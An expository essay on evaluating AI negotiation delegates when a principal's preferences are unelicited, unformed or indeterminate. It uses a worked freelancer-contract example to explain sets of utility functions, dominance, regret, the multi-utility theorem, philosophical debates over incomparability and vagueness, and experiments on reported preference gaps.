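# Unelicited and indeterminate preferences in scoring AI delegates

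## The delegate, the principal and the set of utility functions used for scoring

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates on a person's behalf and can commit that person to a deal. The person is the delegate's *principal*, a term from agency law, which sets out what lawyers, brokers and other human agents owe the people they act for. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), a paper on training small language models to bargain, defines a delegate as an agent that holds the principal's preferences in trust and has authority to take actions with real consequences. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, gives a disputed refund, a medical bill and the sale of a bicycle as typical jobs.

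Unlike milder kinds of help, a delegate has the authority to commit the person it acts for. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of giving people the same language model in a bargaining game with 243 participants. An advisor suggested moves but left the decision to the person, a coach criticised moves the person had drafted, and a delegate played on the person's behalf. People can reject an advisor's suggestion if it overlooks something they never mentioned, but they discover a delegate's oversight only after it has acted.

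The *evaluator* judges how well the delegate served the principal. Evaluators usually write down one utility function for the principal, a rule that gives every possible deal a number, and score the delegate by the number its deal gets. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a test of agents that book meetings and negotiate prices, the scheduling agent starts with a value between 0 and 1 for every slot in its user's day. It gets an outcome score of 1 for booking the best slot open to both sides and 0 for booking the slot the other side likes most. Liu measures surplus from a reservation value, the worst terms the principal will accept, which each scenario specifies. Zhu and colleagues gave their players random private values for coloured chips, because preferences fixed in advance provide an objective standard of performance. The method works in these tests because the experimenters supplied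 the preferences.

Real principals supply much less. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed 69 employees for under ten minutes each about what they might sell or buy. Claude agents then struck 186 deals for them without consulting them again. One employee ended up with a second copy of a snowboard he already owned. Anthropic commented that a human probably would not have bought the same snowboard twice, but also that the agent had modeled his taste with uncanny accuracy. Both comments seem right, so the deal is hard to score. Many utility functions fit the answers from such a short interview, and they give different scores to some of the deals.

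### A freelancer and four contracts

A small case makes the disagreement exact. A freelancer sends a delegate to find the next contract. Only two features matter, pay and flexibility, each on a scale from 0 to 100, and the utility of a contract is a weighted average of them:

u(contract) = w × pay + (1 − w) × flexibility

The weight w then captures everything about how this person trades one feature against the other. Few people could state such a number, and the freelancer has not. What the record holds is two comparisons:

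- A contract with pay 70 and flexibility 40 is at least as good as one with pay 40 and flexibility 60. The extra 30 of pay must therefore be worth at least the lost 20 of flexibility, so 30w ≥ 20(1 − w), which gives w ≥ 0.4.
- A contract with pay 40 and flexibility 75 is at least as good as one with pay 55 and flexibility 40. Here 35(1 − w) ≥ 15w, which gives w ≤ 0.7.

So w lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7, and the record yields nothing more. The delegate finds four contracts on offer.

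| Contract | Pay | Flexibility | Utility | at w = 0.4 | at w = 0.5 | at w = 0.6 | at w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 30 | 30 + 50w | 50.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| B | 50 | 65 | 65 − 15w | 59.0 | 57.5 | 56.0 | 54.5 |
| C | 62 | 46 | 46 + 16w | 52.4 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 57.2 |
| D | 45 | 55 | 55 − 10w | 51.0 | 50.0 | 49.0 | 48.0 |

An evaluator who uses a single utility function has to pick a value of w. At the midpoint of the range, 0.55, A scores 57.5 and B scores 56.75, so a delegate that signed B loses marks. At w = 0.5, B scores higher, and the delegate would lose marks for signing A instead. Nothing the freelancer said favours 0.55 over 0.5, so the lost marks come from the evaluator's choice of weight.

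Decision analysis has the same problem. When UTA, a popular technique, is used to fit utility functions to a person's comparisons, many functions usually fit. Belahcene, Labreuche and colleagues (2015) point out in *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* that UTA then uses an arbitrary completion, which fills in the missing rankings in one of many possible ways.

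### Completeness, indifference and the scoring set

A person's preferences are *complete* if, for any two deals, the person considers one at least as good as the other. Standard utility theory assumes completeness, although von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of expected utility theory, called the assumption "very dubious" as an idealization of reality (quoted in Cailloux and Destercke, 2017, *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*).

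*Indifference* is consistent with completeness because it ranks two deals as exactly equal. Any small improvement to one of them then makes it preferred. A *gap* is a pair of deals that the record leaves unranked, and they usually stay unranked after a small improvement to one of them. A and B form a gap. If A's pay rises from 80 to 81, its utility at w = 0.4 rises from 50 to 50.4, still far below B's 59, while at w = 0.7 A stays far ahead. If the freelancer had been indifferent between A and B, that extra point of pay would have made A preferred. A shrug when asked to choose between A and B could indicate either indifference or a gap.

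The evaluator can keep all the values of w instead of picking one. The *scoring set*, U, is the set of utility functions that the evaluator accepts as possible standards for judging a deal. For the freelancer, U contains one function for each w from 0.4 to 0.7.

That set depends on the freelancer's comparisons and on the assumption that utility is a weighted average. The assumption excludes other functions that fit the comparisons, and this can change which contract is best. Suppose the freelancer cares only whether pay reaches 60 (enough for the rent) and whether flexibility reaches 45 (enough for the school run), with equal credit for each. This utility function fits both recorded comparisons and makes C the best contract, since only C passes both tests. Under weighted averages, C is never best, as shown in the next paragraphs. The analysis of the four contracts uses only weighted averages,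 but an evaluator with a real principal would need a reason to do so.

Comparisons can also conflict. If one implied w ≥ 0.7 and another w ≤ 0.4, no function would fit both and U would be empty. *Partial Information, Dominance, and Potential Optimality in Multiattribute Utility Theory* treats the consistency of a person's statements as a separate question from dominance and potential optimality.

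**Dominance.** One deal dominates another when it has higher utility under every function in U. B dominates D whatever the weight, because it offers more of both features. C has less flexibility than D and scores higher only when w exceeds about 0.35, so it dominates D only because what the freelancer said rules out lower values of w. A does not dominate D, since at w = 0.4 D scores 51 and A scores 50. A delegate that signs D when B is available has therefore failed under every function in U, but if A were the only alternative, it would be debatable whether signing D was a failure.

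A deal is **potentially optimal** when it is best under at least one function in U. The utilities of A and B are equal when 30 + 50w = 65 − 15w, which gives w = 7/13, or about 0.54. B is the best of the four deals below that weight and A is the best above it, so both are potentially optimal.

C is never the best contract, although no single contract dominates it. C beats A whenever w is below about 0.47, and beats B whenever w is above about 0.61. A coin toss between A and B would deliver average pay of 65 and average flexibility of 47.5, both higher than C's. The average of A's and B's utilities therefore exceeds C's utility at every weight, so at least one of the two contracts must beat C, but which one depends on w. A delegate that signs C has chosen a contract that no admitted standard ranks first, but nobody can name one contract that would certainly have been better.

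Theorists have not agreed on what "optimal" means in such cases. *Efficient Inference and Computation of Optimal Alternatives for Preference Languages* (2024) sets out several natural definitions based on the same elicited statements, including being undominated and being optimal in at least one model of those statements. Cailloux and Destercke describe the same split in the theory of decisions under uncertain probabilities, where one school keeps every undominated act and another keeps only acts that are best under at least one probability distribution. C is undominated but is not optimal in any model.

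**Regret.** Dominance and potential optimality give yes-or-no answers. Regret gives an amount. Hyafil and Boutilier (2004), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, consider an automated system that must decide for a user when all it has is a set containing the user's utility function. The regret of a decision d under a function u is the utility lost by taking d instead of the best decision available:

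R(d, u) = max over d′ of u(d′) − u(d)

If w is 0.7, for example, signing B instead of A leaves the freelancer 65 − 54.5 = 10.5 points worse off. A deal is potentially optimal exactly when its regret is zero under some u in U. C is not potentially optimal, because its regret is above zero under every u in U.

### The multi-utility rule

Comparing deals under a whole set of functions may look like a makeshift for evaluators who lack information. It also has an exact foundation. Let p and q be deals, possibly risky ones, such as a contract with a bonus that the client may or may not pay. The *multi-utility rule* is:

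p is at least as good as q if and only if the expected utility of p is at least as high as that of q for every u in U.

When p comes out at least as good as q and q also comes out at least as good as p, the two have equal expected utility under every u, and the person is indifferent. When p is ahead under some u and q under another, the rule gives no ranking. (Strict preference under the rule requires only that p never fall behind and pull ahead somewhere. Dominance as defined above asks for a little more, a lead under every u.)

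*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) had already developed a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory without completeness. This version keeps a single utility function. If the person prefers p to q, then p has the higher expected utility, but a higher expected utility no longer implies a preference. For the freelancer, any weight strictly between 0.4 and 0.7 gives such a function.

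Such a function is a good guide to action, since a delegate that maximizes utility at w = 0.5 will never sign D when B is available. But it is a poor scoring standard because one cannot recover the person's preferences from it, as Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) observe of Aumann's approach in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. At w = 0.5, B leads D by 7.5 points and A by 2.5. One cannot tell from these numbers alone that the lead over D follows from what the freelancer wants and the lead over A from the choice of 0.5.

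Dubra and colleagues recover the whole preference by using a set. They start from preferences that are reflexive (every deal is at least as good as itself) and transitive, but not necessarily complete, and add two conditions:

- *Independence*: if p is at least as good as q, the ranking survives when one mixes both with the same third lottery in the same proportion.
- *Continuity*: if p is at least as good as q at every step of a converging sequence of pairs, the ranking also holds in the limit.

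They prove that preferences over lotteries meet these conditions if and only if some closed and convex set U of continuous utility functions represents them by the multi-utility rule. The possible outcomes must form a compact metric space, as any finite list of contracts does. The familiar theorem with one utility function is the special case of complete preferences. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014) state in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* that preferences that satisfy the other axioms are complete if and only if U can be a single function.

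More than one set U can give the same comparisons. Adding averages or positive multiples of functions already in U, with or without an added constant, changes no comparison, and neither does removing functions that can be rebuilt this way from those that remain. The freelancer's whole range of weights, from w = 0.4 to w = 0.7, therefore ranks every pair of contracts exactly as the two endpoint functions do, so an evaluator can check dominance using only those two.

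Testing potential optimality, however, requires the full range of utility functions, even though the two endpoint functions describe the same preferences. A fifth contract, with pay 66 and flexibility 50, would lose to B at w = 0.4 (56.4 against 59) and to A at w = 0.7 (61.2 against 65), but would beat both in the middle of the range, around w = 0.54. An evaluator who kept only the endpoint functions would record that this contract is never best.

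### Two readings of one set

The mathematics so far leaves open what the set U is a set *of*. Two research traditions use the same rule and answer differently.

Robust ordinal regression is a family of methods for helping a person choose among options that differ on several criteria. The analyst collects some comparisons and keeps every value function that reproduces them. Corrente, Greco and Słowiński (2012), in *Robust Ordinal Regression in case of Imprecise Evaluations*, use the kept functions to define two relations. Option a is *necessarily* preferred to b when its value is at least as high as b's under every kept function, and *possibly* preferred when this holds under at least one. B is necessarily preferred to D, while A and B are each possibly preferred to the other. Possible preference is not transitive. D is possibly preferred to A, at weights just above 0.4, and A is possibly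 preferred to B, but D does not beat B at any weight.

Here U is usually a list of candidates for one unknown function. We call this the *candidate reading*. The freelancer has a w, perhaps 0.63, but the analyst knows only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.7. Cailloux and Destercke note that the missing rankings in such methods stem from a lack of knowledge, since enough further comparisons could in principle single out one complete relation. An analyst may also include incomplete rankings among the candidates, so using the method does not strictly require assuming a hidden w.

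Expected multi-utility theory instead starts with incomplete preferences and uses U to describe them. No single member of U is the true utility function. Dubra and colleagues give the example of a coalition whose members have different objectives. Suppose the freelancer is instead a studio of two partners, one with w = 0.4 and the other with w = 0.7, who take one contract over another only when both agree. The studio ranks B above D but does not rank A against B. Neither partner's weight is the studio's, and further questioning would not reveal a third weight that is. On this *whole-set reading*, a single freelancer's preferences can be incomplete in the same way.

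Danan and colleagues note that one might allow incomplete preferences either because individuals may be intrinsically indecisive or because an observer may have only partly identified their complete preferences. The same theorem covers both cases. Cailloux and Destercke ask whether incompleteness is "absence of knowledge or knowledge of absence", and they show that the answer changes what one may infer from a given fact. Suppose an analyst learns that a person prefers neither b nor c to a. If the person has a complete ranking without ties, they must prefer a to both. If the ranking may be incomplete, the analyst can conclude only that no option is preferred to a.

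In the freelancer's case, if the evaluator learns that the freelancer does not prefer B to A, the two readings differ in what this adds. On the candidate reading, the evaluator now knows that w is at least 7/13, so B can rank first only if it ties with A. On the whole-set reading, the evaluator has learned nothing, because the description already specified that the freelancer does not prefer B to A.

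The meaning of regret also depends on the reading. Hyafil and Boutilier define it as the loss when u is the user's true utility function, and on the candidate reading some u in the set is the true one. If the freelancer's weight is 0.7, the delegate that signed B lost its principal 10.5 points, even if no one ever finds out. On the whole-set reading, no single u is the true one, and signing B is a loss of 10.5 points under one of the freelancer's utility functions and a gain under another. D is a bad choice on both readings, but they differ on A and B. Since U is the same set either way, an evaluator needs evidence about the freelancer to choose between the readings.

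## Three reasons why a ranking can be missing

The freelancer's record does not rank contract A (pay 80, flexibility 30) against contract B (pay 50, flexibility 65). Quite different people could have produced the same record.

One freelancer quit an agency last year because it kept everyone at their desks until eight. The freelancer would choose B over A without hesitating, but the interview stopped after two comparisons and late hours never came up. The preference for B is *unelicited*, meaning that the principal already has it and would state it if asked.

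Another freelancer has only worked fixed hours and cannot picture working with a flexibility of 30, which in practice means that the client can call a meeting at a day's notice. Seeing a typical month's calendar would be enough for this person to rank the two contracts, but until then they have no ranking to record. The preference is *unformed*, meaning that the principal lacks it now but would form it after an explanation, an example or time to think.

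A more experienced freelancer has worked on both sorts of terms for ten years, understands both offers in detail and has considered the choice for a month. A has better pay and B has better hours, but neither seems better overall. They do not seem equal either, because slightly higher pay on A would not decide the matter. If no further information or reflection would change this, the preference is *indeterminate*, and there is no ranking to find, not even a tie.

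A single gap can have more than one cause. Suppose the freelancer answers two more questions, ranking (60, 50) at least as high as (50, 60), and (40, 65) at least as high as (50, 50), with pay written first. These answers narrow w, the weight on pay, from 0.4–0.7 to 0.5–0.6, and the freelancer has nothing more to add. B is still ahead at w = 0.5 and A at w = 0.6. The weights now ruled out were in the range only because nobody had asked these questions. The rest of the gap is unformed or indeterminate, and we can't tell which from the answers.

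Machine learning has tended to treat these cases alike. In preference-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns from people's judgments about which of two behaviours is better. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, note that a person may call two options incomparable because the data are incomplete, the request is ambiguous, or the person sees a real conflict between objectives such as speed and safety. Practical systems do not separate these causes and discard the answers. The model that Drago and colleagues propose keeps the answers but treats them all as signs of conflict. It assumes that the more the objectives conflict, the more likely a person is to answer "incomparable". If a freelancer gave that answer because the offer was confusing, the model would still learn that pay and flexibility conflict.

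### Gaps that people expect to close

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew a related distinction in 1997. Incompleteness is *tentative* when a person has not yet ranked some pairs but might rank them all with more deliberation or information. It is *assertive* when the person affirms that a pair has no ranking, so the comparison is not "waiting to be resolved with, say, more information".

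For the freelancer, an unformed preference is tentative incompleteness, and an indeterminate one justifies assertive incompleteness. An unelicited preference is neither, because the freelancer has already made the comparison. But an evaluator who has only the record should treat an unelicited preference as tentative too, because asking the freelancer one more question would settle it.

People can misjudge why a ranking is missing. The inexperienced freelancer might declare after five minutes that A and B are too different to rank, when checking a calendar would have decided between them. People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that more thought or information would fill every gap. Sen argues against this in the lecture *Reason and Justice*. Sound reasoning can end in a partial ordering, with an option that nothing beats but that is not at least as good as every other. The experienced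 freelancer's month of thought may therefore have been sound reasoning that ended without a winner.

The distinction has consequences for what a person should do while the gap is open. Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde (2020), in *On the aversion to incomplete preferences*, model them by asking how a person values menus of options. They represent tentative and assertive incompleteness as two separate relations, which gives three possibilities for a menu that contains both A and B:

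- If the person prefers A to B, the menu is exactly as good as A alone, since B adds nothing.
- If the gap is tentative, the menu is better than either contract alone, because the person expects to know later which one to take.
- If the gap is assertive, the menu is worse than either contract alone.

The last of these depends on Arlegi and colleagues' assumption that having to choose between options one cannot rank is unpleasant in itself. Their example is Sophie in William Styron's novel, who would rather not have had to choose which of her children would live. Someone who does not mind such choices, or who likes having options, would not value the smaller menu more. Whether or not such choices are unpleasant, keeping options open *as a way of choosing better* has value only if the person expects to be able to rank them before having to choose.

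Suppose B's client will hold the offer for a week in return for a point of pay. The freelancer who needs to see a calendar should probably accept, but the experienced freelancer would give up the point and still have no ranking at the end of the week. The value of waiting depends on the deadline as well as on why the ranking is missing. If the freelancer needs a trial month to form a ranking but has to sign on Friday, waiting until Friday is worth no more than it would be if the preference were indeterminate.

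Arlegi and colleagues also separate two forms of the discomfort. In the intrinsic form, any unranked pair makes a menu worse. In the instrumental form, an unranked pair makes it worse only if no option on the menu beats either member of the pair. On the original range of weights, A and D are unranked, but B beats D. Adding D to a menu of A and B therefore makes the menu worse in the intrinsic form and makes no difference in the instrumental form. The instrumental form seems the better fit for someone who must sign one contract and will never sign D.

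### The small-improvement argument

All this assumes that a gap can be something other than a tie. The usual reason for believing so is the small-improvement argument, versions of which go back to the 1950s. Andersson and Herlitz, in their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), describe it as currently the most influential argument of its kind. Let A+ be contract A with its pay raised from 80 to 81.

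1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B.
5. So A and B are not equally good, and none of the three standard relations (better, worse, equal) holds between them.

This holds when w can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.6. A+ beats A by at least half a point at every weight in the range. But neither A+ nor B beats the other across the whole range, because B leads 57.5 to 55.5 at w = 0.5 and A+ leads 60.6 to 56 at w = 0.6.

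One can also measure how much A would have to improve to settle the ranking. With its flexibility fixed at 30, A loses to B at every weight from 0.5 to 0.6 if it pays 73, and never falls behind B if it pays 85. Any whole-number pay from 74 to 84 leaves a gap, whereas a single point would break a tie. On the original range of 0.4 to 0.7, the gap is so wide that even the maximum pay of 100 would not put A ahead of B at every weight.

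The argument rules out indifference as a description of the freelancer's attitude, but it does not establish why the ranking is missing. Suppose the freelancer has a settled weight of 0.52 but knows only that it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. B then scores 57.2, higher than both A (56) and A+ (56.52). Asked to compare B with either A or A+, the freelancer says "I can't tell". Asked to choose between A+ and A, the freelancer picks A+, because more pay for the same flexibility is better at any weight. Someone with no weight to discover would give the same answers.

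The difficulty lies in steps 1 and 3, which are that neither contract is better and that A+ is not better than B. The freelancer's answers support only the weaker claim that the freelancer cannot tell whether one is better. Flanigan and Halstead (2018), in *The Small Improvement Argument, Epistemicism and Incomparability*, illustrate the difference with two carrots, one of them in a locked safe. Nobody can measure both, but either one is longer or they are the same length. For the unsure freelancer, A and B could even be exactly tied, since they score the same if the unknown weight is 7/13.

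Donald Regan, a legal philosopher, attributed every such case to uncertainty. As Raleigh (2023) reports in *The argument from small improvement is a red herring*, Regan held that a fully rational person would never judge that A and B are neither better nor worse than each other, and that A+ is better than A but not better than B. She would judge only that she was uncertain. This account is reasonable for a freelancer who has not thought for long, but less convincing for the one with ten years' experience, who would have to be uncertain about something that neither the contracts nor a month of reflection has revealed.

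### Which assumption to give up

Raleigh has a more basic objection. Step 4 is a form of *transitivity*, the principle that rankings carry over from one pair to the next, and the argument can be reversed by assuming completeness instead. If neither A nor B is better and every pair has a ranking, A and B must be equally good. But A+ is better than A and not better than B, so transitivity fails. Both arguments start from the same three judgments about the contracts. Taken at face value, these judgments show that completeness and transitivity cannot both hold, but rejecting completeness rather than transitivity requires a separate reason.

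Intransitive preferences are not absurd, because different features of the options may stand out in different comparisons. The freelancer might compare A+ with A by looking at the invoice, where a point of pay is obvious, and compare either of them with B by imagining an ordinary week, where it would go unnoticed.

The standard defence of transitivity is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person with cyclic preferences back where they started but with less money. Raleigh replies that a person who sees the pump coming may be able to refuse the trades. Money pumps for transitivity also usually assume completeness, so it is odd to rely on them when completeness is in dispute. Still, intransitive preferences are supposed to compel a person to make the losing trades, while incomplete ones at most permit it. Raleigh leans weakly towards transitivity in the end, but insists that the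 small-improvement argument cannot be what supports it.

If the two partners who must agree on every contract have weights of 0.5 and 0.6, their studio ranks A+ above A and ranks neither of them against B, and its preferences are transitive throughout. So one can accept all the judgments about the contracts, and transitivity as well, without contradiction. This makes incompleteness a coherent option, though it doesn't prove that an individual's mind works like the studio. *Small amendment arguments* treats the small-improvement argument as one of three with the same structure and derives the exact rationality conditions under which they reveal incompleteness. It adds that these arguments arguably threaten the possibility of rational choice only if the relation is complete.

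Someone who keeps completeness and gives up transitivity will say that the experienced freelancer is indifferent between A and B, but that this indifference is not transitive. On this view, no preferences are indeterminate, so every missing ranking is either unelicited or unformed. An evaluator who uses a set of utility functions has already rejected this view, because the multi-utility rule always gives a transitive ranking.

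### Incomparable or on a par

If completeness fails, one option is to accept that A and B have no ranking and call them *incomparable*. The philosopher Joseph Raz, whose work Andersson and Herlitz review, argued that some things must be incomparable because having certain relationships partly consists in refusing to exchange them for money. A person who would name a price for time with a spouse does not quite have that kind of marriage. If the freelancer's flexibility means being home when a child gets back from school, there may be no wage that counts as its equivalent.

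This freelancer, however, has already traded pay against flexibility, judging in the first recorded comparison that an extra 30 of pay at least made up for losing 20 of flexibility. The case for incomparability therefore has to rest on the weaker claim that pay and flexibility matter in such different ways that no common scale ranks every combination of them.

The philosopher Ruth Chang denies that such options are incomparable. Her chaining argument, which Andersson and Herlitz summarise with a poet and a series of worsening novelists, also applies to contracts. If A's pay is cut to 73, B is plainly better, so the two are comparable. Chang finds it hard to believe that a small change in a single respect could make two comparable things incomparable. If she is right, restoring A's pay one point at a time never makes the contracts incomparable, and A at 80 is still comparable with B. Since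 neither is better and they are not equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being *on a par*.

The chaining argument looks worryingly like the ancient paradox of the heap, which concludes that adding grains never makes a heap because no single grain makes the difference. The argument also counts against parity. Somewhere between 73 and 74, the contract goes from worse than B to on a par with it, and Flanigan and Halstead object that this boundary is just as sharp as the one Chang rejects.

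Parity is more convincing as a description of what people do next. In her own chapter in the collection, Chang considers someone choosing between careers in investment banking and interior design. She argues that when options are on a par, a person may *commit* to a feature of one of them, which creates a new reason for choosing it, or may *drift* into one for the reasons that already exist. Suppose the experienced freelancer decides to be someone who is home by four. B may now be better than A for them, although it was not better yesterday and they have learned nothing new about either contract.

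This complicates the line between unformed and indeterminate preferences. The freelancer who looks at a calendar and the one who commits both end up with a ranking, but only the first learns something about the contract. Parity therefore suggests that an indeterminate gap can end without anyone discovering an answer. It also implies that an evaluator who finds a settled preference today cannot infer that it already existed last week, before anyone asked about it.

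### Vague or unknowable

Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy caused by the vagueness of "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". "Bald" is vague because some men are borderline cases, with no definite answer to whether they are bald. "Better for this freelancer" may also be vague, and A and B may be a borderline case.

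The moral philosopher John Broome develops this view in another chapter of *Value Incommensurability*. A vague word has several *sharpenings*, acceptable ways of making it precise. In the freelancer example, each weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gives a sharpening of "better". A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening, as "B is better than D" is. "A is better than B" is true on some sharpenings and false on others, so it is neither definitely true nor definitely false. But on every sharpening A is better, B is better or they are equal, so it is definitely true that one of the standard relations holds, although it is indeterminate which.

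Broome once used what he called the collapsing principle to argue quickly that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Under this principle, Y is definitely better than X if X is definitely not better than Y and it is not definite that Y is not better than X. He now accepts a counterexample from Luke Elson, who prefers large countries for holidays and cares about nothing else. Ireland is definitely not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so the principle implies that France is definitely better. Given Elson's tastes, France must then be definitely large. But the same reasoning applied to France and China, which is definitely large, implies that France is definitely not large.

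Broome now relies mainly on the fact that gaps seem to have degrees. Take two contracts with flexibility 30, one paying 84 and the other 74. Neither definitely beats B, but the one paying 84 beats B at every weight above about 0.51, while the one paying 74 does so only above about 0.59. The better-paid contract therefore seems closer to beating B, and sharpenings explain this because it beats B on more of them. If both contracts were simply incomparable with B, we would need a further theory to explain the difference.

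A sequence of choices tests the rival views further. On Monday the freelancer can have A+ or B and takes B. On Tuesday the client behind A+ offers contract A, which pays one point less, and the freelancer switches to it. Each choice seems acceptable on its own, yet the freelancer ends up with A after turning down A+. (Broome's own example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who stays with his mother instead of taking a fairly safe passage to join the Free French, and the next day chooses a more dangerous passage.) The mistake is hard to find if the options are incomparable, but if "better" is vague, there definitely is one, because at every weight at least one of the two choices was wrong. Taking B over A+ was wrong at weights above about 0.53, and taking A over B was wrong at weights below about 0.54.

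Chang thinks this view of hard choices is backwards. If every pair of options had a ranking, a person would only have to find out what to do and do it. Hard choices leave room to change direction, and sometimes doing so leaves a person worse off. This defence is easier to accept in the case of someone who leaves banking for design and returns ten years later than in the case of a freelancer who loses a point of pay between Monday and Tuesday.

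Her other objection is harder to answer. People can settle whether a borderline bald man is bald by deciding to call him bald, but the freelancer can't settle which contract is better by deciding to call B better. Defenders of vagueness have suggested that the remaining doubt comes from high stakes, or from knowing that others might have decided differently. Chang replies that the doubt persists even when a teacher compares two children's finger paintings and little depends on the result. Similarly, an evaluator who sets w at 0.55 because it is the midpoint has not settled which contract is better.

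On the vagueness view there are still three kinds of gap, but indeterminate gaps are less empty than incomparability suggests. Each weight in the range is a legitimate way of making the freelancer's preferences precise, though none is the one true weight. Neither the candidate reading of the scoring set nor the whole-set reading fits this exactly.

Flanigan and Halstead accept that the terms may be vague but draw the opposite conclusion, using a different theory of vagueness. According to *epistemicism*, vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can ever locate, so there is a precise number of hairs at which a man stops being bald. If epistemicism is true and small-improvement cases are borderline cases, then A is better than B, or B is better than A, or they are equal, and people who call them incomparable have mistaken an unknowable ranking for a missing one. Flanigan and Halstead work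 out what follows if both conditions hold, without defending either.

One argument against incomparability is that if "creative" has a sharp threshold, one musician may be just above it and another just below. The first is then more creative, even if they work in such different ways that no listener could tell. So there are rankings in some cases where other views say there are none. Some small improvement would presumably make the lesser musician exactly equal to the other, and anything better than one of two exactly equal things is better than the other. If so, the two musicians are not incomparable.

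Epistemicists also ask where the zone begins. In the model, the zone's edges are at 73 and 85, but a real freelancer would find it as hard to say at what pay the choice stops being easy as to choose between A and B. Epistemicism explains both difficulties as ignorance of a boundary that exists, while other theories need a separate explanation for the edges.

This view requires the freelancer to have an exact weight, though nothing seems to determine it. English speakers might somehow settle the threshold for "creative" through how they all use the word, but no such community settles one freelancer's weight. If every choice, feeling and considered judgment this person would ever have fits 0.52 and 0.58 equally well, it is unclear what could make 0.52 correct. Chang similarly finds it hard to believe that, when comparing careers, there is always an exact truth about whether one more dollar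 of salary makes the difference.

Under epistemicism, a ranking exists in both the experienced freelancer's case and the unelicited one, but the two gaps are still different. The freelancer who left the agency would state a preference if asked, while the experienced one could not, no matter how good the question. The epistemicist therefore still has three kinds of gap, and describes the experienced freelancer's as a ranking that is permanently out of reach.

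### Preferences that asking creates

Research on *constructed preferences* casts doubt on the idea that a ranking exists before anyone asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of work in psychology and behavioural economics on how people assemble preferences on the spot from cues such as the framing of the question and the comparison on offer. People favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate and turn against it when they hear the equivalent mortality rate. Their expressed preferences also depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people about their preferences is itself an intervention in how those preferences form.

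If that is right in general, the freelancer had no view about A and B until the interviewer mentioned them. The interviewer might have produced a preference for A by asking about the money first, or for B by asking about the school run first. That preference can also outlast the conversation, because people often value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. If the freelancer picks B under mild pressure, they may care more about flexibility the following week, and a second interview would then seem to confirm the first.

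Taken to the limit, this view leaves no unelicited preferences. Every missing preference would be unformed until somebody asked, and the questioner would share responsibility for the result. But the same review gives good reasons not to go that far. Kanwal and Tran describe preferences as layered, with momentary wants that shift easily and goals, identity commitments and broad values that last much longer. They also report that choosing changes preferences most often when the initial preference was weak or uncertain.

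The freelancer who quit over the late evenings had a firm preference before any interview, and rewording the question would be unlikely to reverse it. No framing should make D look better than B once the freelancer sees that B offers more pay and more flexibility. Construction probably matters most when someone who has never worked on such terms compares options like A and B. For that person, the difference between an unelicited and an unformed preference is one of degree, since they may already lean slightly towards flexibility and form a full preference only when asked.

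## What experiments show about people who cannot rank options

An interviewer who makes the freelancer choose between contracts A and B will get an answer, whether or not the freelancer has a ranking to report. Danan (2005), in *Dissertation Abstract*, points out that someone with complete preferences could have made any choice that an indecisive person makes from a pair. Economists who want to observe missing rankings therefore have to let people do something other than choose. They have let people say that they don't know, pay to decide later, or leave the decision to chance. All of these methods fail to detect some missing rankings, and most also wrongly count people who do have a ranking.

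### Letting people say that they do not know

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) used the most direct method. Participants compared pairs of gambles whose payouts depended on whether Merriam-Webster's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else. Participants could rank either gamble above the other, rank the two exactly the same, or say they did not know how they ranked them.

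It is hard to give people a reason to use "I don't know" honestly. If the experimenters toss a coin whenever someone says it, people who enjoy coin tosses will say it too. Nielsen and Rigotti instead told participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes from their answers and then, much as a delegate would, pick a gamble for them from a pair they had never seen. The algorithm ignored any question answered with "I don't know". Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they had a view and to say "I don't know" when an answer might mislead the algorithm.

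Of the 639 people in the main sample, 39% said "I don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons. Those who did gave that answer 3.3 times on average, and it accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons.

The participants seem to have understood the difference between a gap and a tie. When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to report ties between similar gambles and gaps between dissimilar ones. This suggests that small trade-offs are easier to judge than large ones, so people would probably have trouble ranking A and B, which differ by 30 points of pay and 35 of flexibility.

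An unelicited preference cannot show up as "I don't know" in this design, because someone who has a ranking can report it. The answer could still reflect either an unformed or an indeterminate preference. To test whether people gave this answer because they did not know how likely a verb was, Nielsen and Rigotti repeated the experiment with about 300 new people and told them the exact odds. In this group, 37% said "I don't know" at least once, almost the same share as before. Most of the gaps in people's rankings therefore seem to come from their attitudes to risk rather than from missing information about the odds.

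Answering "I don't know" does not show that a person's preferences are indeterminate, because people took about ten seconds on average to give that answer, which is little time for reflection. Someone who could not say how much risk is worth taking might know after an evening's thought.

With more complex options, the share of people who reported a gap rose to 76%. For this version, Nielsen and Rigotti recruited 200 new participants, replaced some payoffs with symbols and wrote others as awkward formulas. One gamble paid $14 or x and another paid $14 or y, and 36% of people said they could not rank them. Since x was $2 and y was $5, anyone who knew the values would have seen that the second gamble was better. These preferences were simply unformed. Nielsen and Rigotti expect complex choices to produce more incompleteness in general, which is plausible, but a principal who is stuck on a confusing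 offer may only need it stated more clearly.

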